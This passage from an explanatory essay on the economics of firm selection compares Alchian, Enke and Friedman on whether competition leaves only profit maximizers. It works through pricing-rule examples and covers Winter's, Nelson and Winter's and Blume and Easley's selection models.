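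### Alchian, Enke and Friedman compared

In *On Maximizing Profits* (1951), Enke took a position between Alchian's and Friedman's. He made a stronger claim than Alchian about the firms that survive, but limited it to firms in active competition.

| | What competition selects | How good the survivors are | What economists can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alchian | Firms with a positive realized profit | Better than their actual rivals, though perhaps far from the best possible | Which existing kinds of firm a change will help, and so how the industry will shift |
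| Enke | Firms that, by luck or skill, reach the best position while competing actively | At or very near the optimum, in the long run | The behavior of the whole industry, as if every firm maximized its long-run profit |
| Friedman | Behavior consistent with maximizing expected returns | Close to what a fully informed maximizer would achieve | The behavior of individual firms, under a wide range of circumstances |

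Active competition makes Enke's conclusion plausible. If anyone can open a shop and supply the good at 40 a unit, the price falls to 40, as in the earlier example. A shop with a unit cost of 42 then loses 2 on every unit and closes. At this price a firm can earn at most an ordinary return, so any firm that does worse makes a loss. To meet Alchian's requirement that it cover its costs, a firm must therefore do as well as possible.

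This works only if somebody has found the method that costs 40. If the cheapest method in use costs 45, the price settles at 45, and firms using that method survive because they are the best of those that have tried, as in Alchian's race. Friedman reaches much the same conclusion as Enke but leaves out the condition that firms compete actively, and he applies the conclusion to individual firms as well as whole industries.

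Vromen (2011), in *Allusions to Evolution*, finds the same difference in tone. Alchian warned economists not to be overconfident about using selection to justify the maximization hypothesis, whereas Friedman apparently saw no reason for caution. Vromen thinks Friedman mainly wanted to restore confidence in the hypothesis. This would explain why he gave so little attention to the conditions under which selection works, though they are still just as important.

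Vromen also finds it odd that Friedman did not recommend that biologists treat leaves as maximizers. If selection justifies treating survivors as maximizers, it should do so in biology as well as in economics. Friedman preferred the explanation that leaves grow where there is sunlight, because it belongs to a more general theory that covers many other phenomena and has passed more tests. By that standard, a good general theory of how firms grow and fail should be preferable to the hypothesis that they maximize. Friedman's answer was that nobody had yet produced an alternative that economists would accept.

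Philosophers disagree about how the argument from selection fits into Friedman's essay. Vromen reads the argument as a claim that the hypothesis accurately describes the firms that survive. Hoyningen-Huene gives selection a smaller part. He thinks Friedman treats leaves, billiard players and firms in the same way, by replacing the real cause of their behavior with an imaginary calculation. On this reading, a sketch of a theory of selection gives a first reason to think that the calculation and the real cause have about the same effect, but the final justification must come from successful predictions.

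Hoyningen-Huene contrasts such a substitution with the assumption of a vacuum, which is a simplification. A physicist can improve the formula for a falling ball by gradually adding what it leaves out, such as air resistance, but no series of small corrections will turn a shopkeeper's habit into a calculation. He compares the hypothesis about firms to a model of the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, which physicists used successfully even though they knew that the nucleus consists of particles.

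Mäki distinguishes two uses of "as if". Saying that a ball falls as if in a vacuum means that it falls as if gravity, a real force, were the only one acting. Saying that leaves grow as if they were seeking sunlight refers to a desire that does not exist. Mäki wants to read Friedman's essay as an attempt to describe real causes, so he sets aside the leaf example. He thinks anyone who relies on selection to justify the claim that firms behave as if they were maximizing profits must also explain how selection works.

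Hoyningen-Huene's reading fits the text better, since Friedman ranked the record of predictions above selection. But it groups the player with the leaf, even though practice explains the player's skill. His reading also shows a gap in the argument. A substitute needs to have the same effect as the real cause only in the situation under study. If selection is our reason for expecting the same effect, we have no reason to expect it where selection has not yet operated.

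### What "as if" leaves open

Friedman wanted economics to make correct predictions about "any change in circumstances". Knowing that firms behave like maximizers today is not enough for this, because two pricing rules can produce the same price at today's costs and different prices when costs change. To predict what a firm will do immediately after a change, before selection has had time to work, we need to know something about what causes its behavior.

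Biologists often separate these questions. *A Tale of Two Classics* illustrates the distinction with sunflowers, which turn toward the sun because selection favored plants that did. This is the ultimate explanation; it explains why the plants have this trait rather than another. The proximate explanation is the physiological mechanism that makes each plant turn. This mechanism need not resemble the ultimate explanation, as long as it reliably produces the right behavior. *A Tale of Two Classics* accepts Friedman's "as if" argument up to this point, because biologists often predict a species' traits by assuming its members maximize fitness. But a mechanism that was reliable in the past may not be reliable in new conditions; for example, a sunflower under a lamp grows toward the lamp, whether or not this benefits it.

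The philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn argued in *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994) that explanations of this kind need not refer to psychology. They thought theories of rational choice work best where people's circumstances leave them little choice. Competition restricts a firm far more than a budget restricts a consumer, so they expected the theory to work better for firms than for consumers, and better for political parties than for voters. In such cases, the constraints on the firm or party explain its behavior, whatever the people in it want.

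One of Friedman's examples shows how this could work. He described a hypothesis that employers in competitive industries discriminate significantly in hiring only if their other workers or their customers object to a group, regardless of how prejudiced the employers themselves are. He said this hypothesis could be taken to "assume" that employers care only about money. On Satz and Ferejohn's view, we could drop this assumption if competition were strong enough. An employer who turned away good workers out of prejudice would have higher costs than his rivals and would lose business to them, however much he valued his prejudice.

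The explanation is also weaker where competition constrains firms less. A shopkeeper with no rivals can act on his prejudices and stay in business, so to explain his behavior we have to ask what he wants. Even when competition is strong, it explains something about the industry and not about the individual firm. If every shop that charged 44 has closed, we can explain why all the remaining shops charge 70, but not why a particular owner does, since he may charge 70 because his father did.

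In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), the philosopher and social scientist Jon Elster set strict conditions for explaining a behavior by its function, meaning a benefit that it brings. The behavior must produce the benefit without anyone intending it and without the beneficiaries recognizing the connection. The benefit must then keep the behavior going through causal feedback. Elster objected that social scientists often identified a benefit and assumed that the feedback existed.

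Friedman's argument contains a feedback loop, because profitable behavior brings in money that keeps the firm in business or allows it to grow. In the example, the price of 70 pays the rent, so the shop stays open and goes on charging 70. But an economist still has to show that this happens in a given industry. Suppose firms that add a customary margin to their costs avoid price wars. This benefit helps explain the custom if firms without it have gone bankrupt, but not if firms that cut their prices have done equally well or if a trade association enforces the custom. If managers keep the custom because they have noticed that it prevents price wars, their intention explains it, and selection is not needed.

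Daniel Dennett asked what more there is to having a goal than behaving as though one had it. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. We decide what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. People usually predict a chess computer's moves this way, by asking what the best move would be, because they cannot follow its program step by step. Dennett held that anything whose behavior we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really has beliefs and desires, in the only sense that matters.

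On this view, a firm that behaved like a maximizer in many kinds of circumstances would have profit as a goal, whatever its managers were thinking. Dennett tried to keep the idea from applying to everything. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is, and believes it can do so by standing still, does not help us predict anything we did not already know. Leaves are harder to rule out. Friedman pointed out that the hypothesis that they seek sunlight sums up a long list of rules about slopes, shade and neighboring trees, so it saves effort, but only for predicting where leaves grow. The hypothesis about firms is supposed to cover prices, wages, hiring and investment, and the more of these it predicts correctly, the more natural it is to say that the firm has a goal.

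In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha asked when it makes sense to treat an evolved entity as an agent. His main condition is unity of purpose, which means that the entity's evolved traits contribute to a single overall goal. Most of an animal's traits help it survive and reproduce, so it usually makes sense to treat the animal as an agent. But some genes increase their own chance of reaching the next generation at the expense of the animal that carries them. If many of an animal's genes did this, its traits would serve competing goals, and it would make less sense to treat the animal as an agent.

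A firm can fail this condition even when it behaves as if it were maximizing profit. Suppose a firm's sales manager always argues for lower prices, because he is paid for each unit sold, and its finance manager always argues for higher margins. They compromise on 70, which happens to be the most profitable price. If the sales manager leaves, the price goes up to 80, although nothing in the market has changed. Neither manager was aiming for maximum profit, and the firm had no procedure that would keep the price at 70, but an outsider who saw only that price would have thought the firm was maximizing its profit.

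### Telling a good fit from a goal

Imagine three shops, each alone in its town and each charging 70, the most profitable price when a unit costs 40. In the first, the owner charges what his father charged. In the second, a clerk follows a written instruction to change the price by 1 every month, in the same direction as the last change if profit rose and in the opposite direction if it fell. The owner of the third wants as much profit as possible, so he has estimated how sales depend on the price and uses that estimate to calculate the most profitable price.

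The first shop's behavior fits the goal of maximum profit only in the conditions where its price proved successful. The second shop's behavior is goal-directed, meaning that it changes with circumstances so as to reach the same outcome. In the third shop, a represented goal also causes the behavior. The owner has in mind an outcome that does not yet exist and acts to bring it about, which we can call internal striving. As long as nothing changes, all three shops satisfy Friedman's hypothesis, and if studying the market costs money, the first makes slightly more than the third.

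To distinguish the first shop from the others, we need to change the conditions and watch how each shop responds. If the unit cost rises to 50, the best price becomes 75. The first owner keeps charging 70. The clerk tries 71, finds that profit has risen from 300 to 309, and continues until he reaches 75, where it is 325. The third owner goes straight to 75. A rise in the average price across many towns would not be enough to show that shops had adjusted, because the average can also rise when shops with low prices close. We also can't rely on selection to remove the first shop, because it still makes 300 after rent.

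One such change may not be enough. A shopkeeper whose only rule is to raise his price by half of any increase in cost would also go straight to 75. But suppose the unit cost stays at 40 and the town grows, so that demand is now 120 minus the price. The best price is then 80. The shopkeeper stays at 70, because his rule responds only to cost, while the clerk works his way up to 80. We therefore need to know which changes a firm can adjust to before we can say how far its behavior is goal-directed.

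The clerk is harder to distinguish from the third owner, since both end up at the best price. One difference is that the clerk responds only to past results, while the owner responds to what he expects. Suppose both hear a convincing but false report that demand has grown to 120 minus the price. The owner raises his price to 80 at once, and his profit falls from 600 to 500. The clerk ignores the report and continues his monthly changes. The owner's mistake is good evidence that his beliefs about the market cause his decisions.

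To find out whether the owner's goal causes them too, we could change the goal and leave the market alone. Suppose he decides to serve as many customers as he can without making a loss. If his price depends on his goal, he can work out that he should charge 46 and do so immediately, even if he has never charged anything like it. Similarly, an expert billiard player who can make a difficult shot can usually miss it by an inch if we ask him to. The clerk's instruction refers only to profit, so somebody would have to rewrite it, and the clerk would then have to find the new price step by step.

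None of these tests is conclusive, because a long enough list of rules could imitate any set of responses we thought to check. Dennett would not be much troubled by this if the imitation kept working in new situations. Someone who thinks that a goal requires internal striving would also want to see how the firm makes its decisions. Suppose a firm's records show that it compared profit forecasts at several prices and chose the price with the highest forecast. If an arithmetical error in one forecast changed the price it chose, the forecasts were guiding the decision and were not written afterwards to justify it.

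## What must hold before selection leaves only maximizers?

Shops that charge 70 for different reasons make the same profit as long as nothing changes, so competition doesn't favor the owner who would respond best to a change. This is a problem for Friedman, who wanted to predict how firms respond. Sidney Winter began studying Friedman's argument in 1959, as a graduate student at Yale. In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, Winter (1964) tried to identify the circumstances in which selection would produce an industry of maximizers.

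Winter used simple mathematical models of an evolving industry. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he recalled that whether Friedman's conclusion held in these models depended on several key assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. He also admitted choosing his firms' decision rules mostly for mathematical convenience. Such models can show that Friedman's conclusion does not follow from his premises, but not how often it is false of real industries.

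### One price, two rules

Suppose again that each town has one shop, which buys its goods at 40 a unit, pays a rent of 300, and sells a number of units equal to 100 minus its price. Half the owners set their price by adding 75 percent to the unit cost, and the other half add a fixed 30. Each is a decision rule, a firm's standing way of choosing actions based on its circumstances. At a unit cost of 40, both rules give the most profitable price, 70. Every shop then makes 900 before rent, so selection cannot favor either rule, however long these conditions last.

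At any other cost, the rules give different prices:

| Unit cost | Best price (profit before rent) | Fixed margin of 30 | Markup of 75 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 (1,600) | 50 (1,500) | 35 (975) |
| 40 | 70 (900) | 70 (900) | 70 (900) |
| 50 | 75 (625) | 80 (600) | 87.50 (469) |
| 60 | 80 (400) | 90 (300) | 105 (no sales) |

If the cost falls from 40 to 20, the theory predicts that the price will fall by 10. Shops with a fixed margin cut their price by 20, and those with a percentage markup cut theirs by 35. All of them stay open because they can still pay the rent. An owner who uses the percentage markup makes 75 more than before, so he has no reason to suspect that he could have made another 625.

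Both kinds of shop move their prices in the direction the theory predicts, and Machlup thought it could predict only the direction. But the size of the change often matters too. Suppose the government puts a tax of 10 on each unit, and owners treat it as part of their cost. A shop that maximized its profit would raise its price to 75, sell 25 units and pay 250 in tax. A shop with a fixed margin would pay 200, and a shop with a fixed percentage markup would pay only 125.

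A market rewards firms for what they do under the conditions that arise, whereas economists mostly use the theory to predict what firms would do under other conditions. Selection therefore gives us reason to trust a firm's responses only to the kinds of change its industry has already been through. If the unit cost had once stayed at 60 for a few years, the shops with a markup would have sold nothing and closed, while those with a fixed margin would have made just enough to pay the rent. An economist who arrived after the cost had returned to 40 would find only shops with fixed margins. He would still be wrong to expect a price of 60 if the cost then fell to 20, because these shops would charge 50.

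### How quickly does a better rule spread?

Selection works through growth as well as closure. Suppose successful owners build chains by opening shops in other towns just like their own. Each town is a separate market, so the growth of a chain does not change the price that suits any other shop. (Where growing firms sell in the same market, it does.) If each type of firm grows at a steady rate, then every year:

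new share = old share × the type's growth factor ÷ the average growth factor

A growth factor of 1.05 means growth of 5 percent. The average gives each type a weight equal to its share of the industry.

Suppose one type starts with 1 percent of the shops and grows by 5 percent a year, while all the others grow by 3 percent. The total number of shops grows by 3.02 percent in the first year, so the faster type then has about 1.02 percent of them. The ratio of its share to the others' combined share starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.05/1.03 each year. The faster type therefore needs about 125 years to reach 10 percent and ln 99 ÷ ln(1.05/1.03), or about 239, years to reach 50 percent. Only the ratio of the growth factors matters, so selection would work at the same speed in a shrinking industry with the same ratio.

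We can calculate growth rates from the pricing rules. Suppose opening a shop costs 20,000 and chains spend all their profit on opening more. At a unit cost of 20, a chain of 100 shops that charged the best price would make 130,000 after rent, enough to grow by 6.5 percent a year. A chain with a fixed margin would grow by 6 percent and one with a percentage markup by about 3.4 percent. If maximizers began with 1 percent of the shops and competed only with markup chains, they would need about 150 years to reach half. They would need almost 1,000 years against fixed-margin chains, because selection removes small mistakes much more slowly than large ones. If the unit cost returned to 40, all three types would grow by 3 percent, and selection among them would stop.

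An economist who looks at an industry on a particular date may therefore find many firms following rules that selection will eventually eliminate. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* warns that researchers can be seriously misled if they expect such a snapshot to show the final result of selection. It cites models of competition between organizations that Carroll and Harrison based on evidence from many earlier studies. Competition in these models took a very long time to approach its final state, and in many cases a stronger strategy never displaced a weaker one because the weaker one had gained enough of a foothold early on.

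### Firms must find the best rule and keep it

Selection can only spread a method of doing business that some firm has tried. Each method combines many choices, such as what to stock, whom to hire and how to advertise. Ten choices with four options each give more than a million combinations, so 10,000 firms each trying a different one would cover less than 1 percent. Firms can improve on what they have, but this is harder when the choices affect one another, because a change that helps in one combination may do harm in another. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* cites a model by Daniel Levinthal in which organizations became much worse at finding and reaching better positions as their choices became more interdependent.

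Winter thinks the deepest problem with profit maximization is how it treats a firm's options, not how it views motives. The theory takes those options as given, but what a firm knows how to do depends on what it and other firms have learned so far. Even the cheapest method in use may therefore be far from the best that is physically possible.

For selection to leave only maximizers, a firm that finds a good rule must keep it. Friedman wrote that habit, chance or anything else could cause a firm's behavior, but selection affects habit and chance very differently. In an earlier example, fifty shops charged 44 and closed, while fifty charged 70 and stayed open, so the average price rose from 57 to 70. Suppose instead that every owner chooses between the two prices by tossing a coin each year. About half the shops close in the first year, but about half the survivors then choose 44 for the second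 year, so the average price is about 57 again. After three years only about twelve shops are left, and their next prices will still average about 57.

The habits that Hall and Hitch found among businessmen therefore help the argument from selection, even though they seemed to count against the theory. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, define a habit as an acquired disposition to behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. On this definition, a person can have a habit for years without using it, as an owner may with a rule for what to do if costs fall. Hodgson and Knudsen regard firms as the carriers of habits and routines, whose fate depends on how those firms do in the market. If a shop closes because its markup is too low, its unused habits disappear with it, whether they were good or bad.

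Winter cites research on memory as evidence that routines persist. An experiment by Cohen and Bacdayan suggested that pairs of people who practice a task together store their shared routine in procedural memory, the kind of memory that holds skills. Winter also distinguishes a written procedure from what people repeatedly do. If a shop's instructions say to add 75 percent but its clerk regularly gives discounts, the shop's profit depends on what the clerk actually charges.

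Firms must also copy rules accurately. Hodgson and Knudsen point out that people copy a habit by copying the behavior it produces, and may change the habit in the process. Suppose a newcomer sees a successful shop buying at 40 and selling at 70, and wants to copy its pricing rule. He could reasonably infer that the rule is to add 75 percent, add 30 or always charge 70. All three give the same price until the cost changes, so until then neither he nor the original shop will find out if he has copied the wrong one.

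### Profit must lead to growth, and newcomers must not undo it

Friedman wrote that a successful business acquires resources with which to expand, but its owner also has to spend them on expansion. Suppose the unit cost is 20 and the owners of the maximizing chains take out half the profit. Those chains now grow by only 3.25 percent a year, while the chains with a fixed margin still grow by 6 percent if they reinvest everything. The fixed-margin chains can then rise from 1 percent of the shops to half in about 175 years, even though their rule is less profitable, because their owners save more.

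Selection also depends on money from outside the firm. A bank that recognizes a profitable firm can lend it money to grow faster than its own savings allow. A wealthy owner can keep a losing shop open, as Friedman acknowledged. How closely growth follows profit or efficiency in practice is an empirical question.

New firms can prevent a better rule from taking over even when profit leads to growth. Suppose the number of shops using the better rule grows by 5 percent a year, and the number using the worse rule grows by 3 percent. Newcomers make up 5 percent of all shops each year, with half using each rule. The better rule's share then settles at about 59 percent, where the newcomers lower it each year by as much as selection raises it. If newcomers make up only 1 percent of shops each year, the share settles at about 80 percent.

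Newcomers do no such harm if they copy existing shops at random, because they then follow each rule in proportion to its present share. They can speed up selection if they mostly copy the fastest-growing chains. An economist using Friedman's argument therefore needs to know how newcomers choose their rules.

### Size, luck and changing conditions

A firm can also grow faster for reasons other than its decision rule. Suppose a large chain gets a discount and pays 30 a unit, while a single shop in another town pays 40. The chain always charges 50, so each of its shops makes 700 after rent, though each could make 925 by charging 65. The single shop charges its most profitable price, 70, and makes 600. The chain has the worse pricing rule but can grow faster because of its discount, and it uses the same rule in every new town it enters.

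In evolutionary theory, a harmful trait "hitchhikes" when it spreads together with a helpful one. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* mentions this idea and describes a related theory of William Barnett's, in which large organizations have institutional advantages that protect them from failure. Small organizations without this protection have to be strong competitors to survive. Barnett therefore predicted that large survivors would be weaker competitors than small ones, and he found this in his data.

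Luck can hide differences between rules for a long time. Suppose two firms start at the same size and would grow by 5 percent and 3 percent in an average year, but luck typically moves each firm's growth up or down by 20 percentage points, independently of the year before. The firm with the better rule has only a 59 percent chance of being larger after ten years, and a 76 percent chance after a hundred. If thousands of firms follow each rule, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and the share equation still describes what happens to the two rules. If there are only a few firms, the worse rule may take over by chance.

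Luck is harder to average out when it lasts. The same survey describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's luck carries over from one period to the next and extreme luck is fairly common. Over time, a very good result becomes more likely to reflect luck than skill, and selection can favor less skilled firms.

Conditions must also last long enough for selection to work. Suppose some shops always charge 60 and others always charge 75, while the unit cost alternates between 20 and 50 from year to year. After rent, the first group makes 1,300 in a low-cost year and 100 in a high-cost year, while the second makes 1,075 and 325. Each group does better in alternate years, but both average 700 a year, so neither gains much on the other.

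A shop that changed its price to suit the cost would make 1,300 and 325, an average of 812.50. Repeated changes in cost therefore prevent selection from favoring either fixed price, but favor a shop that responds well. This is a difficulty for Friedman, because selection needs stable conditions to spread the best action but varying conditions to favor the best response. Selection can leave firms that respond to a change in cost as maximizers would only if past changes were frequent enough, and affected profit enough, to influence which firms grew.

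### Firms that search only when they are losing money

An industry can nevertheless reach the result the theory predicts without any maximizers. Winter (1971), in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, used a selection model to prove a theorem about a competitive industry whose firms satisfice. They keep their current rule while results are good enough and search for another only when results fall short. The "innovating remnant" consists of firms that keep trying new methods even when they don't need to.

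A simple industry shows why these conditions matter. Suppose many firms sell in a single market, where the number of units buyers demand is 100 minus the price, and nobody pays rent. Firms can use three production methods, which cost 50, 45 and 40 a unit. At first they all use the most expensive one, and competition keeps the price at 50, so buyers take 50 units. Every firm covers its costs, including an ordinary return, so if all of them satisfice, none looks for a better method. The industry keeps producing at 50 a unit even though it could produce at 40.

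Suppose one firm experiments anyway and discovers the method that costs 45. It makes 5 on each unit and expands, and its extra output pushes the price below 50. The other firms begin to lose money. They shrink or start searching, and eventually the price settles at 45. The remaining firms are satisfied again until an experimenter finds the method that costs 40. The price then falls to 40, and buyers take 60 units. This is the competitive equilibrium from the earlier example, but no firm has compared all the methods and chosen the best.

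The market price pushes firms toward maximum profit, which in the standard theory they reach by calculation. A cost of 50 was good enough while every firm had the same cost, but not once rivals found a cheaper method. By contrast, the owner of the only shop in a town can be satisfied indefinitely with a profit well below the maximum, because no rival's success ever reduces it.

The result holds only if someone eventually tries the cheapest method, successful firms expand, firms stick with a method that works, and the experimenters' failures are too small to disturb the market. The search may take a long time. If only one of 1,000 methods costs 40, and twenty experimenters each try a method at random every year, they will need about 50 years on average to find it. If new methods keep appearing faster than that, the industry may never settle down. Winter ended the article with this kind of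 rivalry, which economists call Schumpeterian competition after Joseph Schumpeter, who saw innovation as the driving force of capitalism.

Satisficing firms also respond differently to good and bad news. If wages rise, every firm may lose money and start searching. If a new machine makes a cheaper method possible, no firm loses money at first, so only the experimenters respond. This would explain why Lester's companies found savings only after their relative labor costs rose, since a satisficing firm would have had no reason to look for them earlier.

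Winter developed these ideas with Richard Nelson, his colleague at RAND, where Alchian had also worked. They drew on Richard Cyert, James March and Herbert Simon's research at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. According to Winter's 2016 essay, the Carnegie researchers wanted an accurate picture of how firms make decisions, but did not use it to analyze whole markets. His own early work had the opposite weakness, because he concentrated on competition and took little care in describing how firms behave.

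In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Nelson and Winter combined the two. Firms in their theory have capabilities and decision rules, and they search for better ones. The most profitable firms tend to drive out the rest. Nelson and Winter simulated this process rather than concentrating on where it ends. They treated it as a Markov process, in which the industry's next state depends only on its present state and on chance. They also warned that the ranking of decision rules by profit may depend on market conditions, as it does for the shops that always charge 60 or 75.

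This kind of theory can make predictions that a comparison of two equilibria would miss. Suppose half the shops add a fixed margin of 30 to unit cost, the other half add 75 percent, and unit cost falls permanently from 40 to 20. Owners apply their existing rules, so the average price immediately falls from 70 to 42.50. The chains with a fixed margin then grow faster. After about 90 years they have nine tenths of the shops, and the average price has risen to 48.50. If some owners search and find the best price, the average may rise further toward 60. The standard theory predicts only a fall from 70 to 60.

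### How close to maximizing is close enough?

Winter asked when selection would favor maximizers. In *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994), Hodgson revisited Winter's critique after three decades of further work on evolution and asked what "maximizing" means in this setting. He argued that the answer is not straightforward.

Making decisions costs money, which makes it harder to say which firm is the maximizer. Suppose the unit cost is 20 and an owner must spend 150 a year studying the market to find the best price. After rent and research he makes 1,150, while an owner who just adds 30 to the unit cost makes 1,200. The first owner is the maximizer if we judge only their prices, but the second does better if we count the cost of deciding, even though he never considered whether research was worthwhile. He would have had to do some research to know that it was not worth 150. Selection may still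 favor his rule, but the rule is then an inexpensive habit that works well enough in present conditions.

Friedman's best defense is that he claimed only that firms behave approximately like maximizers in a wide range of circumstances. Showing that selection leaves some imperfect firms does not refute this claim. If an economist states the range and the predictions are close enough for the purpose, it does not matter that some firms set prices by markup or that selection has not finished.

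Winter grants that a rough rule can serve an engineer well for one purpose without being a sound general theory, and he refers to Friedman's own discussion of falling bodies. He thinks a good theory of the firm would explain when profit maximization is a reasonable working assumption. An economist can use the conditions for selection to help judge this, by looking at how long firms keep their rules, how newcomers choose theirs and which changes the industry has already experienced.

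A shop that follows a pricing rule can come close to the maximum profit. If the unit cost rises from 40 to 45, the best price rises from 70 to 72.50 and gives a profit of 756 before rent. The shop with a fixed margin charges 75 and makes 750, less than 1 percent below the maximum. The shop with a markup charges 78.75 and makes 717, about 5 percent below it. An economist could safely treat these shops as maximizers when predicting their profits.

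He would do much worse at predicting the change in price. The theory predicts a rise of 2.50, but the shop with a fixed margin raises its price by 5 and the shop with a markup raises it by 8.75. In this market, a price that differs from the best one by *d* reduces profit by *d*². Small errors in price therefore reduce profit very little, and selection has very little effect on them. Because the response to a small change in cost is also a small change in price, selection may keep a firm's profit close to the maximum while leaving its response far from the one the theory predicts.

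Correct predictions of the direction of change do not show which theory is better either. Winter gives the example of an economist who challenges a critic to find a hundred-dollar bill on the sidewalk. There are hardly any, but rational choice theory and evolutionary economics both predict this, so the scarcity of bills is not evidence for one over the other. Similarly, a maximizer and firms following either of the simple pricing rules all raise their prices when costs rise.

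The defense is much stronger where anybody can open a shop next door. Suppose there is no rent, the cheapest method costs 40 per unit, and competition has brought the price down to 40. If the unit cost rises to 45 for everyone, shops that keep charging 40 lose money on every unit, and shops that charge 50 attract newcomers who undercut them. Whatever rules the shops use, the price will reach 45 once enough of them have closed or opened. Selection here acts on how shops respond to the cost change, so treating them as maximizers predicts the right price.

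## If selection is the reason, why not model selection itself?

In *Three Essays on the State of Economic Science* (1957), the economist Tjalling Koopmans asked why economists should assume profit maximization at all if competition is what makes its predictions come true. He observed that economists justified the assumption by pointing to the penalty for departing from it. If that is why we believe in it, he wrote, "we should postulate that basis itself and not the profit maximization which it implies". He added that this basis implies profit maximization only in certain circumstances.

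In the book, Koopmans recommended what he called the postulational method, in which economists state their premises openly and deduce the consequences. Leontief (1958), reviewing the book in *The State of Economic Science*, asked who could object to a clear statement of premises. Friedman had stated his premise clearly, but Koopmans regarded it as a conclusion that still needed a proof.

An economist who starts by assuming the maximizing result cannot find out whether selection reaches it quickly, after centuries, only in some markets, or never. Alchian partly avoided this problem because he predicted the effect of a wage rise by asking which firms would close. But when firms grow or close, they also change the prices at which all firms sell, so a full model of selection must explain prices too.

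Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, built a model of selection. They divided the market selection hypothesis into two claims: that competition removes firms that do not maximize profit, and that standard equilibrium theory describes the long-run result. They associated the first claim mainly with Friedman and read Koopmans as attacking the second.

### Firms that live on retained earnings

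In the main version of the model, nobody can borrow, lend or store goods. Workers supply inputs such as labor and spend their whole income every year. Each firm has one owner, who spends part of its revenue on himself and uses the rest to buy inputs for the next year's production. A firm with twice the inputs can make twice the output. A firm's size therefore depends on its retained earnings, the money its owner leaves in it.

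Firms may follow any decision rule that is technically possible and stays within their budget. A maximizer gets the highest revenue it can from the money it has. Owners foresee prices correctly, so if selection fails, bad forecasts cannot be the reason.

Blume and Easley proved that a firm disappears if its discounted return falls ever further behind another firm's. The return, R, is the extra revenue a firm would get next year by spending one more unit of money on inputs now. The discount factor, β, measures the owner's patience. An owner with a β of 0.95 gives next year's satisfaction 95 percent of the weight he gives this year's. To compare firm k with firm h in year t, let

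a(t) = (β of k × R of k in year t) ÷ (β of h × R of h in year t)

If the product a(1) × a(2) × … × a(t) approaches zero as the years pass, firm k's share of all retained earnings approaches zero too.

In the proof, each owner leaves money in his firm until spending one more unit on himself today is worth as much to him as the R units it would return next year, discounted by β. If k's discounted return keeps falling behind h's, the value of extra spending to k's owner must rise without limit relative to its value to h's owner. That value cannot fall to zero for h's owner, because the economy's output limits his consumption. It must therefore become infinite for k's owner, which happens only as his consumption shrinks toward zero. Running the firm down is his best plan given what it earns, so he does it without being forced into bankruptcy.

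A firm can fall behind every year without vanishing. If k's discounted return is 25 percent below h's in the first year, 11 percent below in the second, 6 percent below in the third, and the gap keeps closing at this pace, the product of the yearly ratios of k's return to h's never falls below one half. But if k falls 1 percent behind every tenth year and matches h in the others, the product goes to zero and k eventually vanishes.

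Under the theorem, if two owners are equally patient and have the same technology, a maximizer drives out a firm that never does better than it and keeps doing worse by at least some fixed proportion. This supports the first half of the hypothesis. The theorem applies even to firms in different industries, because the comparison is only between discounted returns.

Patience can reverse the result. Suppose h earns 1.10 for each unit it spends and k earns only 1.08, but h's owner has a β of 0.92 and k's owner has a β of 0.95. If each owner reinvests a fraction β of his revenue, as in the examples below, h grows by 1.2 percent a year and k by 2.6 percent. Firm k takes over the market, although it is less profitable. We saw earlier that firms can win by saving more, and here the owners' preferences determine how much they save. Friedman's argument works only if patience and good management go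 together, or at least do not conflict.

Selection in this model also cannot remove a firm that is the only producer of some good, whatever its decision rule. As the firm's output shrinks, the price of the good rises without limit, and the firm's return rises with it.

### When growth lowers the price

If all owners are equally patient and someone maximizes with each technology, any point where the economy can settle is a competitive equilibrium. The second half of the hypothesis then depends on whether the economy does settle. Nelson and Winter had found that it does in a model with fixed prices and the same technology for all firms. Blume and Easley (2007) point out these restrictions in *Market Competition and Selection*. Under them, the changes in the ranking of rules that Nelson and Winter had warned about cannot arise.

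Suppose one firm makes only bolts and another makes only nuts. Each gets one crate from a unit of labor, and each maximizes profit by spending all its funds on labor. Consumers' satisfaction in a year depends on

(bolts^r + nuts^r)^(1/r)

where r is a number below 1 that measures how easily one good replaces the other. When r is close to 1, people readily switch to the cheaper good. The lower r is, the more they want the two in fixed proportions. The price of bolts divided by the price of nuts equals (bolts ÷ nuts)^(r − 1). If r is −2 and bolts become 10 percent more plentiful relative to nuts, their relative price falls by 25 percent, and the bolt maker's revenue falls by 17 percent relative to the nut maker's. The firm that has grown earns less than before.

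In Blume and Easley's examples, the owners' preferences lead them to reinvest the same fraction of revenue every year. If q is the bolt maker's funds divided by the nut maker's, then

q next year = (q this year)^r

The equilibrium is at q = 1. Suppose the bolt maker starts with four times the nut maker's funds, so q = 4. If r is −0.5, q goes to 0.5, 1.41 and 0.84, and comes within 1 percent of equilibrium in eight years. If r is −0.9, this takes 47 years. If r is −1, q alternates between 4 and ¼ forever. If r is −2, even a starting q of 1.1 leads to 0.83, 1.46, 0.47 and 4.59, and the swings keep growing. All the firms are maximizers in every case, but the economy reaches equilibrium quickly, slowly or never, depending on what consumers want.

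Blume and Easley's own example is a little steadier because the firms are less specialized. Each unit of labor also gives the bolt maker 0.1 crates of nuts, which bring in some money when bolts are cheap, and gives the nut maker 0.001 crates of bolts. (I use bolts and nuts in place of their goods x and y.) The equilibrium is stable as long as r is above about −1.49. Below that, a small surplus of bolts one year causes a larger shortage the next.

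When r lies between −1.49 and −2.22, the economy ends up in a two-year cycle. If r is −2, for example, the bolt maker's share of all funds alternates between 36 and 79 percent instead of staying at its equilibrium value of 54 percent. A crate of bolts costs more than six times as much as a crate of nuts in one year, and about a twentieth as much in the next. In years when bolts are scarce, consumers are as badly off as if they had lost 15 percent of both goods, and in years when bolts are plentiful, 27 percent. As r falls further, the cycle lengthens to four years and more, and eventually the bolt maker's share moves chaotically between about 20 percent and almost 100.

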